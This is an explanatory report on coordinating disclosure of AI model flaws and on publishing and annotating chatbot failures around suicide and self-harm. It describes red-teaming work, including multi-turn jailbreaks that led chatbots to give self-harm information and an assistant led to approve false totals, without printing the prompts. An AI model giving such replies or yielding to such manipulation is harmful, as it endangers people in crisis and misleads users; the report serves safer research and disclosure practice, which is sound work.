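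The case could also make researchers hesitate to report a finding that could take a model away from millions of users, and make developers less willing to put their own assessments in writing. There is no evidence yet of either effect, but both would be easier to avoid if researchers knew in advance who would see their reports and what each grade could lead to.

### Telling the other developers

The bookkeeping researcher still has to notify three more developers and the company that sells the assistant. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Some bounty agreements may not allow it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the terms unclear on whether a participant who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another. Anthropic, by contrast, asks finders in its security policy to send a separate report to every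 affected company.

Developers could themselves pass reports on to other developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this arrangement. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

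FLARE-AI is meant to reduce this work. The finder fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total, and gets a report that other organisations' software can read. The system suggests recipients based on the models named, and the finder chooses among them. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

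One intended destination for FLARE-AI reports is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to the university, the reports enter VINCE, the centre's system for managing them. Specialists review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also issue a public identification number for the flaw, so that companies which built products on the model know they are affected. In the bookkeeping case, this could reach businesses the researcher has never heard of. But the survey lists CERT/CC as accepting vulnerabilities, so a report about distressed users could pass through FLARE-AI's form and still fall outside CERT/CC's remit.

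*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a dedicated centre for AI. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the centre would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data providers, app developers and the sites that host models, and later to the public. It would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house with more power. It would accept reports all year, grade them against one published standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. Those figures would help outsiders compare how companies respond, which they currently have no good way to do.

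Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearing house to check the identity of everyone who submits a report, whereas Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports. Identity checks make sense for someone handling a weapons jailbreak, but they would hinder a user who wants to report what a chatbot said during a mental health crisis. A clearing house that accepted both kinds of report would therefore need different rules for each.

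A clearing house would also hold details of unrepaired weaknesses in the world's most capable models, and thieves would want to steal them. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports. An organisation that grades reports and follows up on repairs has to store those reports, so it would need much better security than most nonprofits have.

### The fix, the embargo and the public account

After the large developer tells the researcher that it has retrained the model, the researcher should repeat the original test many times. If the assistant rejects 20 false totals in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it rejects 200 in a row, the upper limit falls to 1.5%. The researcher should also test cases in which the customer is right and the assistant is wrong, because a model that rejects every correction would pass the first test but be worse at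 bookkeeping. The company that sells the assistant must also switch to the new version, and the researcher can confirm this only by testing the assistant itself.

Because the rate may fall without reaching zero, researchers and the developer need to agree early on what counts as fixed. Otherwise the developer can keep asking for more time, and an embargo that lasts "until the fix" may never end. Setting a deadline for publication avoids this. Cattell and colleagues give the example of researchers, including some at Google, who found they could extract training data from ChatGPT. They told OpenAI, waited the 90 days customary in software, and then published.

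When several developers are involved, waiting for all of them to finish is rarely practical. If each of four developers has an independent 80% chance of finishing within 90 days, the chance that all four do is 41%. A coordinator could grant a short extension to a developer that shows real progress. After that, the researcher can publish the phenomenon but continue to withhold the method while any developers are still working.

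The public account should include the failure rates before and after the repair, the versions tested, and the dates when the researcher told each developer and got an answer. Papers often leave out whether the researchers told anyone. The dates matter because, as Cattell and colleagues acknowledge, companies sometimes reject a report without discussion and then quietly fix the problem. A dated record gives the researcher some credit and lets readers see how long customers went without a repair.

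An embargo can harm ordinary users when they can trigger the behaviour themselves. During those 90 days the assistant goes on approving false totals, and its customers don't know to check them. The researcher can keep the successful exchanges under embargo and warn customers on the first day, since the warning would help a misuser very little. If a chatbot responds dangerously to people in crisis, there is even more reason to warn the public at once, but some readers of the warning will be in crisis themselves.

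## Publishing findings about suicide and self-harm

Writing about suicide and self-harm can hurt the reader directly, whereas a published way to fool a bookkeeping assistant does harm only if somebody uses it. A person in crisis who comes across a detailed account may be at risk even without hostile intentions, technical skill or access to the model.

Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services in other countries.

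### How the decision changes

Chatbots often have ordinary conversations in which they could fail someone in distress. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, cite OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of those people got a harmful reply (an invented rate), that would be more than 12,000 people a week, without anyone attempting a jailbreak. Chatbots can also fail people by overreacting. Krishnan and colleagues warn that treating every disclosure as an emergency can lead to unwarranted involuntary evaluations and discourage people from seeking help again.

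Researchers who study these failures may end up with dangerous replies as well as dangerous prompts. Fixing the model makes the prompts much less useful, but a reply that describes a method of self-harm stays just as dangerous, as does one that contains weapons instructions.

Printing such a reply also has little benefit. The researchers can send it to the developer privately, and other researchers mostly need to know how harmful it was, which they can learn from a clinician's rating. Even a low probability of harm is therefore enough reason to leave the reply out.

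### What the guidelines recommend

*Preventing suicide* (2023) gives international guidelines for writing about suicide. It is the fourth edition of a guide that the World Health Organization (WHO) now produces with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Its 14 recommendations are mainly for journalists, but WHO also addresses them to anyone else who speaks publicly about suicide, which includes researchers.

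WHO is most concerned about descriptions of the method, and advises writers to leave out both the method and the location. If an editor mentions the method anyway, WHO advises doing so only once, in general terms, and in the middle of the story rather than in the headline or opening paragraph.

WHO also recommends telling readers where to find help, preferably at the beginning. Writers should choose a few services, because a long list can be overwhelming, and check the contact details regularly. Checking is harder for a research paper, which stays online for years after its authors have moved on. Researchers can at least refer readers to an organisation that maintains a list of services.

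WHO advises against publishing the details of suicide notes, including final text messages and social media posts. A person's last messages to a chatbot are much the same, even if a court has made them public. WHO also warns against attributing a suicide to a single cause, so researchers who mention a death to explain why their work matters should avoid writing that a chatbot caused it. They should also describe what the chatbot said only in general terms.

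WHO prefers to keep the word "suicide" out of headlines, with exceptions such as articles on prevention. This doesn't suit research papers, which usually need the word in their titles so that other researchers and developers can find them, but the titles can still be plain.

### The evidence on media reports

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) analysed 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports, over periods of up to two months. Its main results combine the 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias.

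After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies). When the reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies). For general reporting on suicide, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides (0.3% decrease to 0.8% increase). General reporting includes both helpful and harmful articles, so their effects may have cancelled out.

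The 30% increase mostly involved methods that were already well established, because Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded from this part of the analysis studies of newly emerging methods that had accounted for less than 5% of suicides beforehand. The reports therefore probably did more harm by drawing attention to a method, or by leading vulnerable people to identify with the person who died, than by teaching people something new. This weakens the case of researchers who defend printing details by saying that anyone could look them up.

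These studies did not measure the effects of research papers. They counted deaths in whole populations, so they can't show whether the people who died had seen the reports. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. A celebrity's death also gets far more attention than a paper about chatbots, and such a paper usually doesn't describe a person readers could identify with.

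However, newspapers may cover a research paper, and people may share its most shocking excerpt. Gunnell (2020), in an editorial on the meta-analysis, pointed out that sharing on social media repeats the exposure and adds unregulated discussion, and that the effects are hard to quantify. The 13% and 30% figures shouldn't be applied to a research paper, but the evidence is a good reason to omit details the paper doesn't need.

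It is less clear whether the guidelines themselves save lives. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines were released, media reports were 33% more likely to leave out the method (interval 15% to 53%, from 12 studies). Only three studies measured deaths. Their combined result was a 3% fall in suicides, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. All 15 studies compared periods before and after the guidelines, so something else may have caused the changes.

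The people who wrote the guidelines also produced much of this evidence. Niederkrotenthaler and Jane Pirkis are authors of both meta-analyses. He was one of two experts with lead responsibility for WHO's 2023 edition of the guidelines, and she led an earlier edition. They know the subject well, but a review by people who had no part in the guidelines would be more convincing.

### Accounts of coping

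Some media reports appear to help. An early study linked stories about coping with a crisis to lower suicide rates, and WHO reports that eight later randomised trials found protective effects from material about coping and prevention. A meta-analysis found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. Random assignment makes the trials better evidence of cause and effect than before-and-after comparisons, but a reduction in suicidal thoughts may not mean fewer deaths.

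There is also some evidence about deaths. The American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the number of a national crisis line. During the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the line received 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides, 5.5% below the expected number. Other events in those weeks could have contributed.

Researchers can give more space to what a good response looks like. They can usually print a chatbot's supportive replies in full, which also gives developers an example to aim for. Nobody should expect a technical paper to have the same effect as a personal account of recovery, though, and adding an uplifting story to a table of failure rates would probably seem odd.

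### The Northeastern University study

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested six chatbots with one series of prompts about self-harm and another about suicide. Some responded appropriately at first but gave harmful information later in the same conversation.

In Schoene and Canca's results table, four of the six chatbots failed the self-harm test, and two of those also failed the suicide test. But they write in the introduction that five of the six gave enough information to answer the user's original question in at least one test. They acknowledge having no rigorous rule for deciding when a chatbot had failed, which may explain the discrepancy.

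Before publishing, Schoene and Canca informed OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic, the makers of the chatbots that failed, and received acknowledgements. They left out the prompts for the strongest attacks, citing guidelines on the ethical reporting of suicide. Researchers with ethics board approval can request full transcripts. Schoene and Canca also hope to publish a full version of the paper once the companies have fixed the problems.

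These were sensible precautions, and many jailbreak papers include fewer. But the paper prints a series of prompts for each test, and it describes some of the replies in more detail than WHO recommends.

Printing the prompts lets other researchers try them on newer models, and lets anyone who doubts the result check it without asking permission. But the paper came out while the companies were still working on the problem, when the prompts were most likely to work for someone in crisis. Withholding only the strongest prompts offers limited protection, because that person needs only one series that works.

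The paper also omits details that would have been safe to publish. It reports whether each chatbot passed or failed, but not how often each would fail in repeated tests. The label "failed" also covers replies that were not equally dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the self-harm test even though, by Schoene and Canca's account, it gave only general academic information and no explicit methods. The paid version of ChatGPT got the same label for much more dangerous replies. A reader who saw only the table would think the two were equally unsafe.

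Schoene and Canca asked a practising doctor to check whether the information in the chatbots' replies could lead to lethal harm. They could have published the doctor's rating of each reply instead of details from the replies, and shared both series of prompts privately with the developers and approved researchers. The public would still have learned which chatbots failed and how badly.

It may be reasonable to publish the prompts after a fix, once they no longer work on any company's model, but not the replies.

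### Protecting the people who wrote the text

Krishnan and colleagues were much more cautious about what they released, although their study had a different purpose. They wanted to know how well software can judge the severity of suicide risk from a written post. They collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist assigned each one to one of four levels:

- **Indicator:** the post mentions suicide but shows no clear sign that the author is at risk.
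- **Ideation:** the author expresses passive thoughts of suicide or significant distress.
- **Behavior:** the author has active thoughts of suicide, with signs such as planning or urgency.
- **Attempt:** the author describes a past or imminent attempt, or is in immediate danger.

Approved researchers can get the posts' ID numbers, the severity labels, the scoring rules, the prompts given to the models and code for retrieving the posts, but not a copy of the text. Applicants must give their names, belong to an identifiable institution and sign an agreement not to redistribute the data, contact the people who wrote the posts or try to identify them.

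Leaving the posts out of the appendix spares readers from coming across hundreds of distressing messages. It also protects the people who wrote them. Removing usernames does little to hide who wrote a post if someone can find the original by searching for a sentence from it. A person who wrote to strangers during a crisis may not want a colleague or relative to find the post in a dataset years later.

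People can also, in effect, withdraw their posts from any later use of the dataset by deleting them, because the code can then no longer retrieve them. With an ordinary download, every copy would still contain the deleted text.

The drawback is that the dataset shrinks when people delete their posts. If they deleted 10%, a team repeating the study would have about 464 left. Those might not be representative, because people may be more likely to delete their most personal posts. The second team could then get different results even if neither team made a mistake. Krishnan and colleagues accept this drawback, which seems right for posts that people never offered for research.

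The identification numbers are not anonymous either, because each one leads to a public post and often to a username. The arrangement therefore depends on people keeping to the agreement. It also works only for text that is already public. Private conversations with a chatbot have no public post to link to, so researchers would have to keep the text themselves under controlled access or do without it.

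### Reporting a failure without the harmful text

A reader can learn a lot from Krishnan and colleagues' results without seeing any posts. OpenAI's moderation tool put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts into Attempt, the most severe level. A developer can see from these counts that the tool exaggerates severity, and at which levels. The tool gives only scores, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between levels by hand, so better cut-offs might reduce the problem.

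They also compared overall performance using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each level equal weight. The best version of the moderation tool scored 0.395, with a 95% interval of 0.354 to 0.439. Claude Haiku 4.5, using instructions written by the psychiatrist, scored 0.562, with an interval of 0.519 to 0.599. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the psychiatrist also wrote the scoring rules and labelled the posts, which may have given Claude an advantage.

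A study of chatbot replies needs two scales, one for how much danger the user is in and one for how harmful the reply is. The table shows how this might look for a chatbot that researchers tested with 200 messages expressing general distress and 200 from people who might be in immediate danger. Actors or clinicians could write the messages, so that no real person's words are involved. **All the figures are invented.**

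| Type of reply | General distress | Possible immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive, with a suitable source of help | 168 (84%; 78–88%) | 130 (65%; 58–71%) |
| Sympathetic, but no source of help | 24 (12%; 8–17%) | 46 (23%; 18–29%) |
| Dismissive or irrelevant | 6 (3%; 1–6%) | 14 (7%; 4–11%) |
| Encourages or assists self-harm | 2 (1%; 0.3–4%) | 10 (5%; 3–9%) |

The percentages in brackets are the measured rate and its 95% interval. The chatbot does worst when the danger is greatest, and a single failure rate of 3% for the last row would have hidden this. The developer also learns that the most common failure is leaving out a source of help, which is probably easier to fix than the rest. None of this would help anyone cause the behaviour or find a method.

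The last row still combines replies of very different severity. A clinician could rate each of those 12 replies, for example from 1 for vague encouragement to 3 for information someone could act on, and the researchers could publish the ratings. Such ratings would have separated Claude's replies from ChatGPT's in the Northeastern study. Graded measurements may also become more useful to companies. Krishnan and colleagues note that since January 2026 a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

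Readers who can't see the text depend heavily on the labels, so researchers should have at least two people independently label a good number of replies and report how often they agree. Krishnan and colleagues had two more psychiatrists rate 20 of the 516 posts, and no two ratings of the same post differed by more than one level. That is encouraging, but 20 is a small sample, and the other 496 labels reflect only one person's judgement.

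Numbers alone can leave a developer unsure what went wrong, and a paraphrase often helps. A paraphrase such as "The user said they could see no future, and the chatbot replied with advice on managing their time" conveys the failure better than the word "dismissive" does, and contains nothing dangerous. A second researcher should compare the paraphrase with the original to make sure it hasn't made the reply sound better or worse.

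Paraphrasing a real person's words takes more care, because changing a few words may not stop someone from finding the original post. Researchers can search for their paraphrase before publishing it. If the post comes up, they should rewrite the paraphrase further or combine details from several posts, and tell readers they have done so.

### What a content warning can do

Schoene and Canca begin their paper with a content warning, which gives readers the chance to stop, or to come back when they feel able to. A warning has to come before the distressing material and describe it in general terms, without naming a method. Researchers should also keep that material out of the main text, so that students and reviewers who have to read the paper can skip it and still understand the findings.

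A warning doesn't make the material any safer. Someone in crisis may read on, and someone looking for a method may take the warning as a sign that the paper contains one. People who see only an excerpt on social media may never see the warning. Including a warning also doesn't show that it reduces distress. Researchers would have to test that by comparing people who read the same material with and without the warning.

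Researchers should decide what to leave out before they write a content warning. If the paper contains no methods and no distressing quotations, it is probably enough to begin with a sentence about the subject and a source of help.

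## Protecting annotators who read self-harm material

Researchers can spare their readers distressing text by publishing ratings and paraphrases, but annotators must first read each original message or reply and label it, for example with a level of risk. In a study of a few thousand texts, one annotator may read hundreds a week.

### Why software cannot do all the reading

A language model can label thousands of texts without exposing anyone to them. But researchers can only measure its accuracy by comparing some of its labels with labels from people, which is how MLCommons discovered its automated judge's mistakes.

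An automated judge can also become less reliable as the model it is judging improves. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of making a model's output less toxic, meaning less rude, insulting or threatening. After the strongest measures, human raters often disagreed with the software's remaining high toxicity scores. The software was especially likely to flag texts containing the word "gay". When one of the researchers read 50 flagged texts, 34% seemed toxic, 32% were false alarms and the rest were unclear. An automated judge of self-harm content could similarly flag a kind reply because it contains the word "suicide".

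Clinical judgement is harder still to automate, because experts disagree. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *VEILED-SH*, built a test of how chatbots respond to indirect expressions of distress, many of them from Singapore. Three clinicians and three peer-support workers labelled the same 30 messages. They recorded what each writer seemed to mean, why the person might have written it and what a good response would do. On average, any two clinicians' labels overlapped by 54.5%, and any two peer-support workers' by 50.7%. (If one person chooses labels A, B and C and another chooses B, C and D, they share two labels out of four, an overlap of 50%.)

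Some of this disagreement is probably reasonable, since a single message reveals little about its writer. Researchers who want to know where experts differ need several of them to read each message, which exposes more people to the material.

### Who does the reading

Some annotators are crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks through a website. They can usually leave whenever they like, but the researchers may never speak to them and are unlikely to notice if someone is struggling. *HarmPot* (2024), a collection of Indian social media posts that might lead to violence, avoided crowdworkers and outside contractors so that the researchers could be sure their safeguards were in place.

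Contracted moderators may spend many hours a week reviewing content for technology companies, often as employees of another firm. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that many lack the benefits that would make mental healthcare affordable.

Clinicians are better prepared than other annotators to read self-harm material, and some studies need them. But when they annotate old posts, they can't ask the writer questions or offer help, as they normally could with a patient, and they will probably never learn what happened to that person.

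Researchers often overlook their own exposure to self-harm material. Two of the *VEILED-SH* researchers each checked the quality of 180 rewritten messages, six times as many as each practitioner labelled, but the paper's welfare statement is about the practitioners. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) lists the people who collect the data, write the code and examine a model's errors among those at risk. A doctoral student who spends a month debugging a self-harm classifier may read more of the material than any paid annotator.

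### DeepMind's early surveys

Two DeepMind studies from 2021 and 2022 asked annotators how the work affected them. The models in both studies are now outdated, and neither study focused on self-harm, but researchers still have few comparable figures.

In the 2021 study, Welbl and colleagues asked contractors who rated text for toxicity whether the task harmed their well-being more than similar work without negative language. They repeated the question roughly every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Most people answered several times, and the researchers counted each person's most negative answer. By that measure, 30.2% said "much more", 32.1% "a bit more", 26.4% about the same and 11.3% less.

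These contractors already had several of the protections that researchers now recommend. Their pay depended on time rather than output, they could switch to other tasks or stop, and they had access to employee support. No more than 30% of the texts had a high automatic toxicity score. There was no comparison group without these protections, so nobody can say how much they helped, but they clearly didn't make the work harmless.

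In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot called Sparrow. In one task, raters tried to get Sparrow to break a rule, such as the rule against making threats. In 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%), raters reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar tasks without harmful language. In the other task, raters read a conversation and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Here 13 of 209 (6.2%) reported a worse effect, though the paper describes the 209 as raters rather than surveys.

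The figures of 62% and 2%, reported a year apart, do not show that the share of people harmed fell, because the percentage depends on whether researchers count people or surveys. If ten annotators each complete ten surveys and six of them have one bad session, 60% of annotators report harm when researchers count each person's worst answer, but only 6% of surveys do.

The way of counting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. If each survey had an independent 2.3% chance of a negative answer, people would have to complete more than 40 surveys each before 62% of them had given at least one. The material was different too. Sparrow's raters could answer that they had seen no harmful language, and 106 of the 120 raters in two pilots did. Raters may therefore have reported little harm mainly because Sparrow rarely produced anything upsetting.

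The surveys would also have missed some of the people who found the work hardest. Contractors new to the 2021 task did not see the first question until they had labelled 100 texts, so anyone who quit earlier would not have answered it. Contractors were also asked only to compare the task with other tasks, so someone who chose "much more" might have felt briefly disgusted or been unable to sleep for a week.

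A better survey would use an established questionnaire to record how each person was doing before the work began and again afterwards. It would report the share of people who ever gave a negative answer, to show how many the work affected, and the share of sessions that led to one, to show how often this happened.

### Newer studies of moderators and red-teamers

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used established clinical measures, but with content moderators. They surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and others data labellers or technical support workers who did not expect to see much graphic content.

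In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. Trained interviewers also assessed everyone in the American sample. Moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

That last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 45 people. The two groups may also have differed before they took these jobs. Moderators were about twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives, and some of those episodes could have come before the job. Both samples included only people who were still working, so they missed anyone who had left because of the distress, which would make the work look safer than it is. But people with symptoms may have been keener to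 take part, which would make it look more dangerous.

These rates shouldn't be applied to someone who labels text for a few weeks, because moderators may see images and videos of extreme violence or child abuse every working day. The findings about working conditions are more useful to researchers. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness had more symptoms of depression. Those who coped by avoidance, were under ongoing stress or often had negative thoughts had more severe PTSD and depression, including three months later. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of distressing content does not explain the risk by itself. A depressed person may take a gloomier view of an employer, so the association with workplace culture doesn't prove that a better culture would prevent depression.

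The amount of content probably matters as well. Gauthier and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which moderators with more exposure to potentially traumatic content reported more distress.

Red-teamers test a model by trying to make it misbehave, often by playing a part over a long conversation. In a self-harm study, a tester might spend an afternoon writing as a person in crisis. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and argue that it has risks that reading alone doesn't, because the tester helps create the distressing exchange. They are particularly concerned about moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs.

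Their argument draws partly on a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real. Those who communicated with the learner only through text also showed stress, but less of it. The argument also draws on more distant comparisons with slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who had killed in war.

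There is also some direct evidence. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but also an Anthropic study whose red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. People who give interviews about the toll of their work or volunteer for a company's study may not be typical.

The Sparrow surveys don't establish whether provoking a chatbot harms raters more than reading conversations with it. Raters who tried to provoke it reported harm less often than those who only read conversations, but the two figures may not be comparable, because one counts surveys and the other apparently counts people. One rater who had tried to provoke the chatbot commented, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said."

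Having actors or clinicians write the test messages, instead of using real posts, may put a heavier burden on the writers. Pendse and colleagues suggest adapting the ways actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators protect themselves.

### Asking about suicide and reading about it

Studies of screening and interviews have generally found that asking people directly about suicidal thoughts does not, on average, increase those thoughts afterwards, despite some people's worry that the question could plant the idea.

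This is reassuring for anyone designing a well-being survey, but it is little evidence of whether annotation is safe. A screening question takes a few seconds and concerns the person's own feelings, and a good interviewer listens to the answer and can arrange help. An annotator reads and labels hundreds of accounts of other people's despair, perhaps including details of what they planned to do.

The research on media reports is closer to annotators' work in one way, because it concerns people who read or hear about somebody else's suicide, but none of it involved paid annotators. *VEILED-SH* is about self-harm, but its ethics statement describes the safeguards without reporting any measure of how the six practitioners felt afterwards. For now, the best researchers can do is assume that repeated exposure carries some risk and measure it in their own studies.

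A survey can reasonably ask annotators whether they have had suicidal thoughts, provided somebody will see the answer promptly and knows what to do. An automatic form that nobody reads until the end of the month would be worse than not asking, because a person who answered "yes" might think help was coming.

### Safeguards before the work begins

Most safeguards for annotators are customary but untested. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), an overview of research on Arabic language technology, lists daily limits, clear ways to opt out, mental health resources and sharing difficult tasks across a team. Kirk and colleagues give fuller advice, which they compare to the rules for handling poisonous gases in a chemistry laboratory. Those rules are based on measurements of how each gas affects the body, but nobody has similar measurements for text. None of the annotation studies compared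 annotators who had a particular safeguard with similar annotators who did not. The studies of moderators provide some indirect support for exposure limits and supportive teams.

The first protection is informed consent. Tan and colleagues told their practitioners in advance that they would read about distress, self-harm and suicide. A good description would also include the number of texts, roughly how many are severe, and whether any describe methods. A warning about "sensitive content" is too vague, since an applicant might expect only swearing.

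Consent given on the first day may not be enough, because people can't always predict how they will react. In the Sparrow study, Glaese and colleagues began with strict limits on each kind of harmful material and allowed more only if raters did not report harm to their well-being. Researchers could do the same with self-harm material by starting with 20 or 30 milder texts and then asking each annotator whether they want to continue.

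Researchers may also want to screen out people at particular risk, and the simplest way is to let them screen themselves. Someone who has recently lost a friend to suicide can read the description and decline without giving a reason. A compulsory questionnaire about mental health would collect private information that the researchers may be unable to protect, and applicants who need the money have an incentive to hide a problem. A private conversation with a clinician outside the project would be better than a questionnaire, if the clinician told the researchers nothing about it.

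Gauthier and colleagues found that negative thoughts predicted later symptoms in a group of working moderators. This doesn't show that an employer could use a questionnaire to identify which applicants would come to harm, so it doesn't justify rejecting applicants who report many negative thoughts.

### Safeguards during the work

*HarmPot* limited its annotators to 200 texts a week, whereas the contractors in DeepMind's 2021 study decided for themselves how long to work. A fixed limit protects people who would otherwise push themselves too hard, but 200 is a customary figure that has not been tested as a threshold. Counting texts also suits short social media posts better than long chatbot conversations, where a limit on hours makes more sense. Tan and colleagues limited the length of their sessions.

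Researchers can also mix distressing texts with ordinary ones, as Welbl and colleagues did. This makes the work less intense but longer. If at most 30% of the texts may be distressing, annotators who have 600 distressing texts to read must also read 1,400 ordinary ones. The ordinary texts are useful if the study needs them anyway, for example to measure how often a judge gives false alarms. If it doesn't, the annotators might prefer breaks to the extra reading.

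Software can hide the worst words until the annotator chooses to see them, much as some moderators work with blurred images. Kirk and colleagues suggest masking harmful words but warn that this might interfere with labelling. In a self-harm study it often would, because the level of risk can depend on whether a message mentions a specific method.

Annotators should be able to skip a text without losing pay. This is hard to arrange if researchers pay for each label. At 50 cents a label, a person who skips ten distressing texts loses $5, which makes skipping hardest for the annotators who most need the money. Welbl and colleagues' contractors earned the same whether they labelled quickly or slowly. In the Sparrow study, raters could skip tasks or whole rules without penalty, and DeepMind's policy was to pay at least a living wage. Researchers also have to make sure that skipping doesn't count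 against an annotator in other ways, such as by lowering a quality score that determines who gets more work.

Annotators are most likely to skip the most distressing texts, so a study that drops skipped texts will make the material look milder than it is. If researchers reassign those texts instead, the most tolerant annotator may end up with all the worst ones. A better approach is to limit how many skipped texts any one person receives and to report how many texts nobody labelled.

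Regular contact with the team gives annotators a chance to talk about what they have read. Kirk and colleagues recommend frequent check-ins, with both individual and anonymous ways to raise a problem. *HarmPot* had a compulsory weekly meeting for "venting out". Because the meeting is compulsory, nobody has to admit to needing it, but some annotators may not want to talk about suicide in front of colleagues or the person who decides whether to renew their contract. They should be able to attend without speaking, or talk to someone else instead.

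Confidentiality agreements can discourage annotators from seeking support. Pendse and colleagues report that many moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements and that companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep vulnerabilities secret. Researchers who withhold dangerous prompts and replies may require similar secrecy from their annotators. An annotator who has signed a strict agreement may be afraid to describe a bad day to a partner or a therapist. The agreement should explicitly allow annotators to discuss with anyone how the work affects them, and to discuss the material itself with a clinician.

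Counselling should be available before anyone needs it. *HarmPot* arranged counselling for its annotators. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that many laboratories can't afford their own service, and suggest using one run by the university or company, or at least pointing people to free resources. A university service can't help a crowdworker in another country, so a team that can't arrange real support for crowdworkers has good reason not to give them this material. Annotators also need to know whom to contact in an emergency, including outside office hours.

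### Safeguards after the work ends

Tan and colleagues offered their practitioners a debriefing. Kirk and colleagues describe debriefing as a discussion in which everyone can say what was difficult and the coordinators explain what the research is likely to achieve. The explanation matters because, as Pendse and colleagues note, most moderators never see the good that their work does. An annotator who has read 400 distressing messages might like to know that a developer changed its chatbot because of that work.

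A debriefing on the last day can't catch problems that appear later. Gauthier and colleagues assessed their American participants again after three months, but DeepMind's surveys took place during the work. Researchers could send a short questionnaire after one month and again after three, and keep counselling available until then. They should also report how many people replied. If 12 annotators start and only five answer the last survey, five good answers don't show that the other seven are well.

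Following up with annotators takes money, and grants often end when the data is complete. The cheapest solution is to budget for it from the start. For a team of six, two extra half-hour interviews each would add six hours of paid time.

### Excluding people with lived experience

People who have been suicidal, or who have cared for someone who was, may be at greater risk from reading this material, but they may also understand it better. A person who has used an online forum during a crisis might recognise a joke as a warning sign, or know that a reply that seemed helpful would have made things worse.

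Leaving out annotators who have been suicidal could change the results. Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' beliefs affected how toxic they judged anti-Black language to be, and they argue that people who experience a harm should help define it. Being the target of racist abuse is not the same as having been suicidal, but in both cases annotators without the experience may agree perfectly while all missing the same thing.

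Excluding a group to protect it can also shift the burden onto another group. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming, one worker described how women gradually took over all tests involving AI-generated pornography after a manager said the work could affect the physical health of the men doing it. This is one person's account of one employer, but it is a good reason to distrust rules about which kinds of people can cope.

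Researchers can include people with lived experience of self-harm without asking them to read hundreds of messages. They can help write the labelling instructions, discuss a few difficult cases or comment on paraphrases. Those who want to label the full set can do so with the same protections as everyone else. In the *VEILED-SH* study, ten experts with relevant mental-health training discussed the categories over three rounds before labelling began, and people with lived experience could contribute in a similar way.

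### How much exposure a study needs

Researchers can reduce exposure most by giving people fewer texts to read. Suppose a study has 2,000 messages, of which 100 are in the most severe category. In the first design, three people label every message, as in *HarmPot*, which had about 2,000 texts in its main set. In the second, a model labels everything and three people check the same random sample of 400. The table applies *HarmPot*'s weekly limit to both. **The other inputs are invented.**

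| | Three people label all 2,000 | A model labels all 2,000, and three people check 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts each person reads | 2,000 | 400 |
| Total readings | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Weeks, at 200 texts a week | 10 | 2 |
| Hours each, at two minutes a text | 67 | 13 |
| Severe texts each person reads | 100 | About 20 |
| 95% interval if the model recognises 80% of the severe texts | 71–87% | 58–92% |

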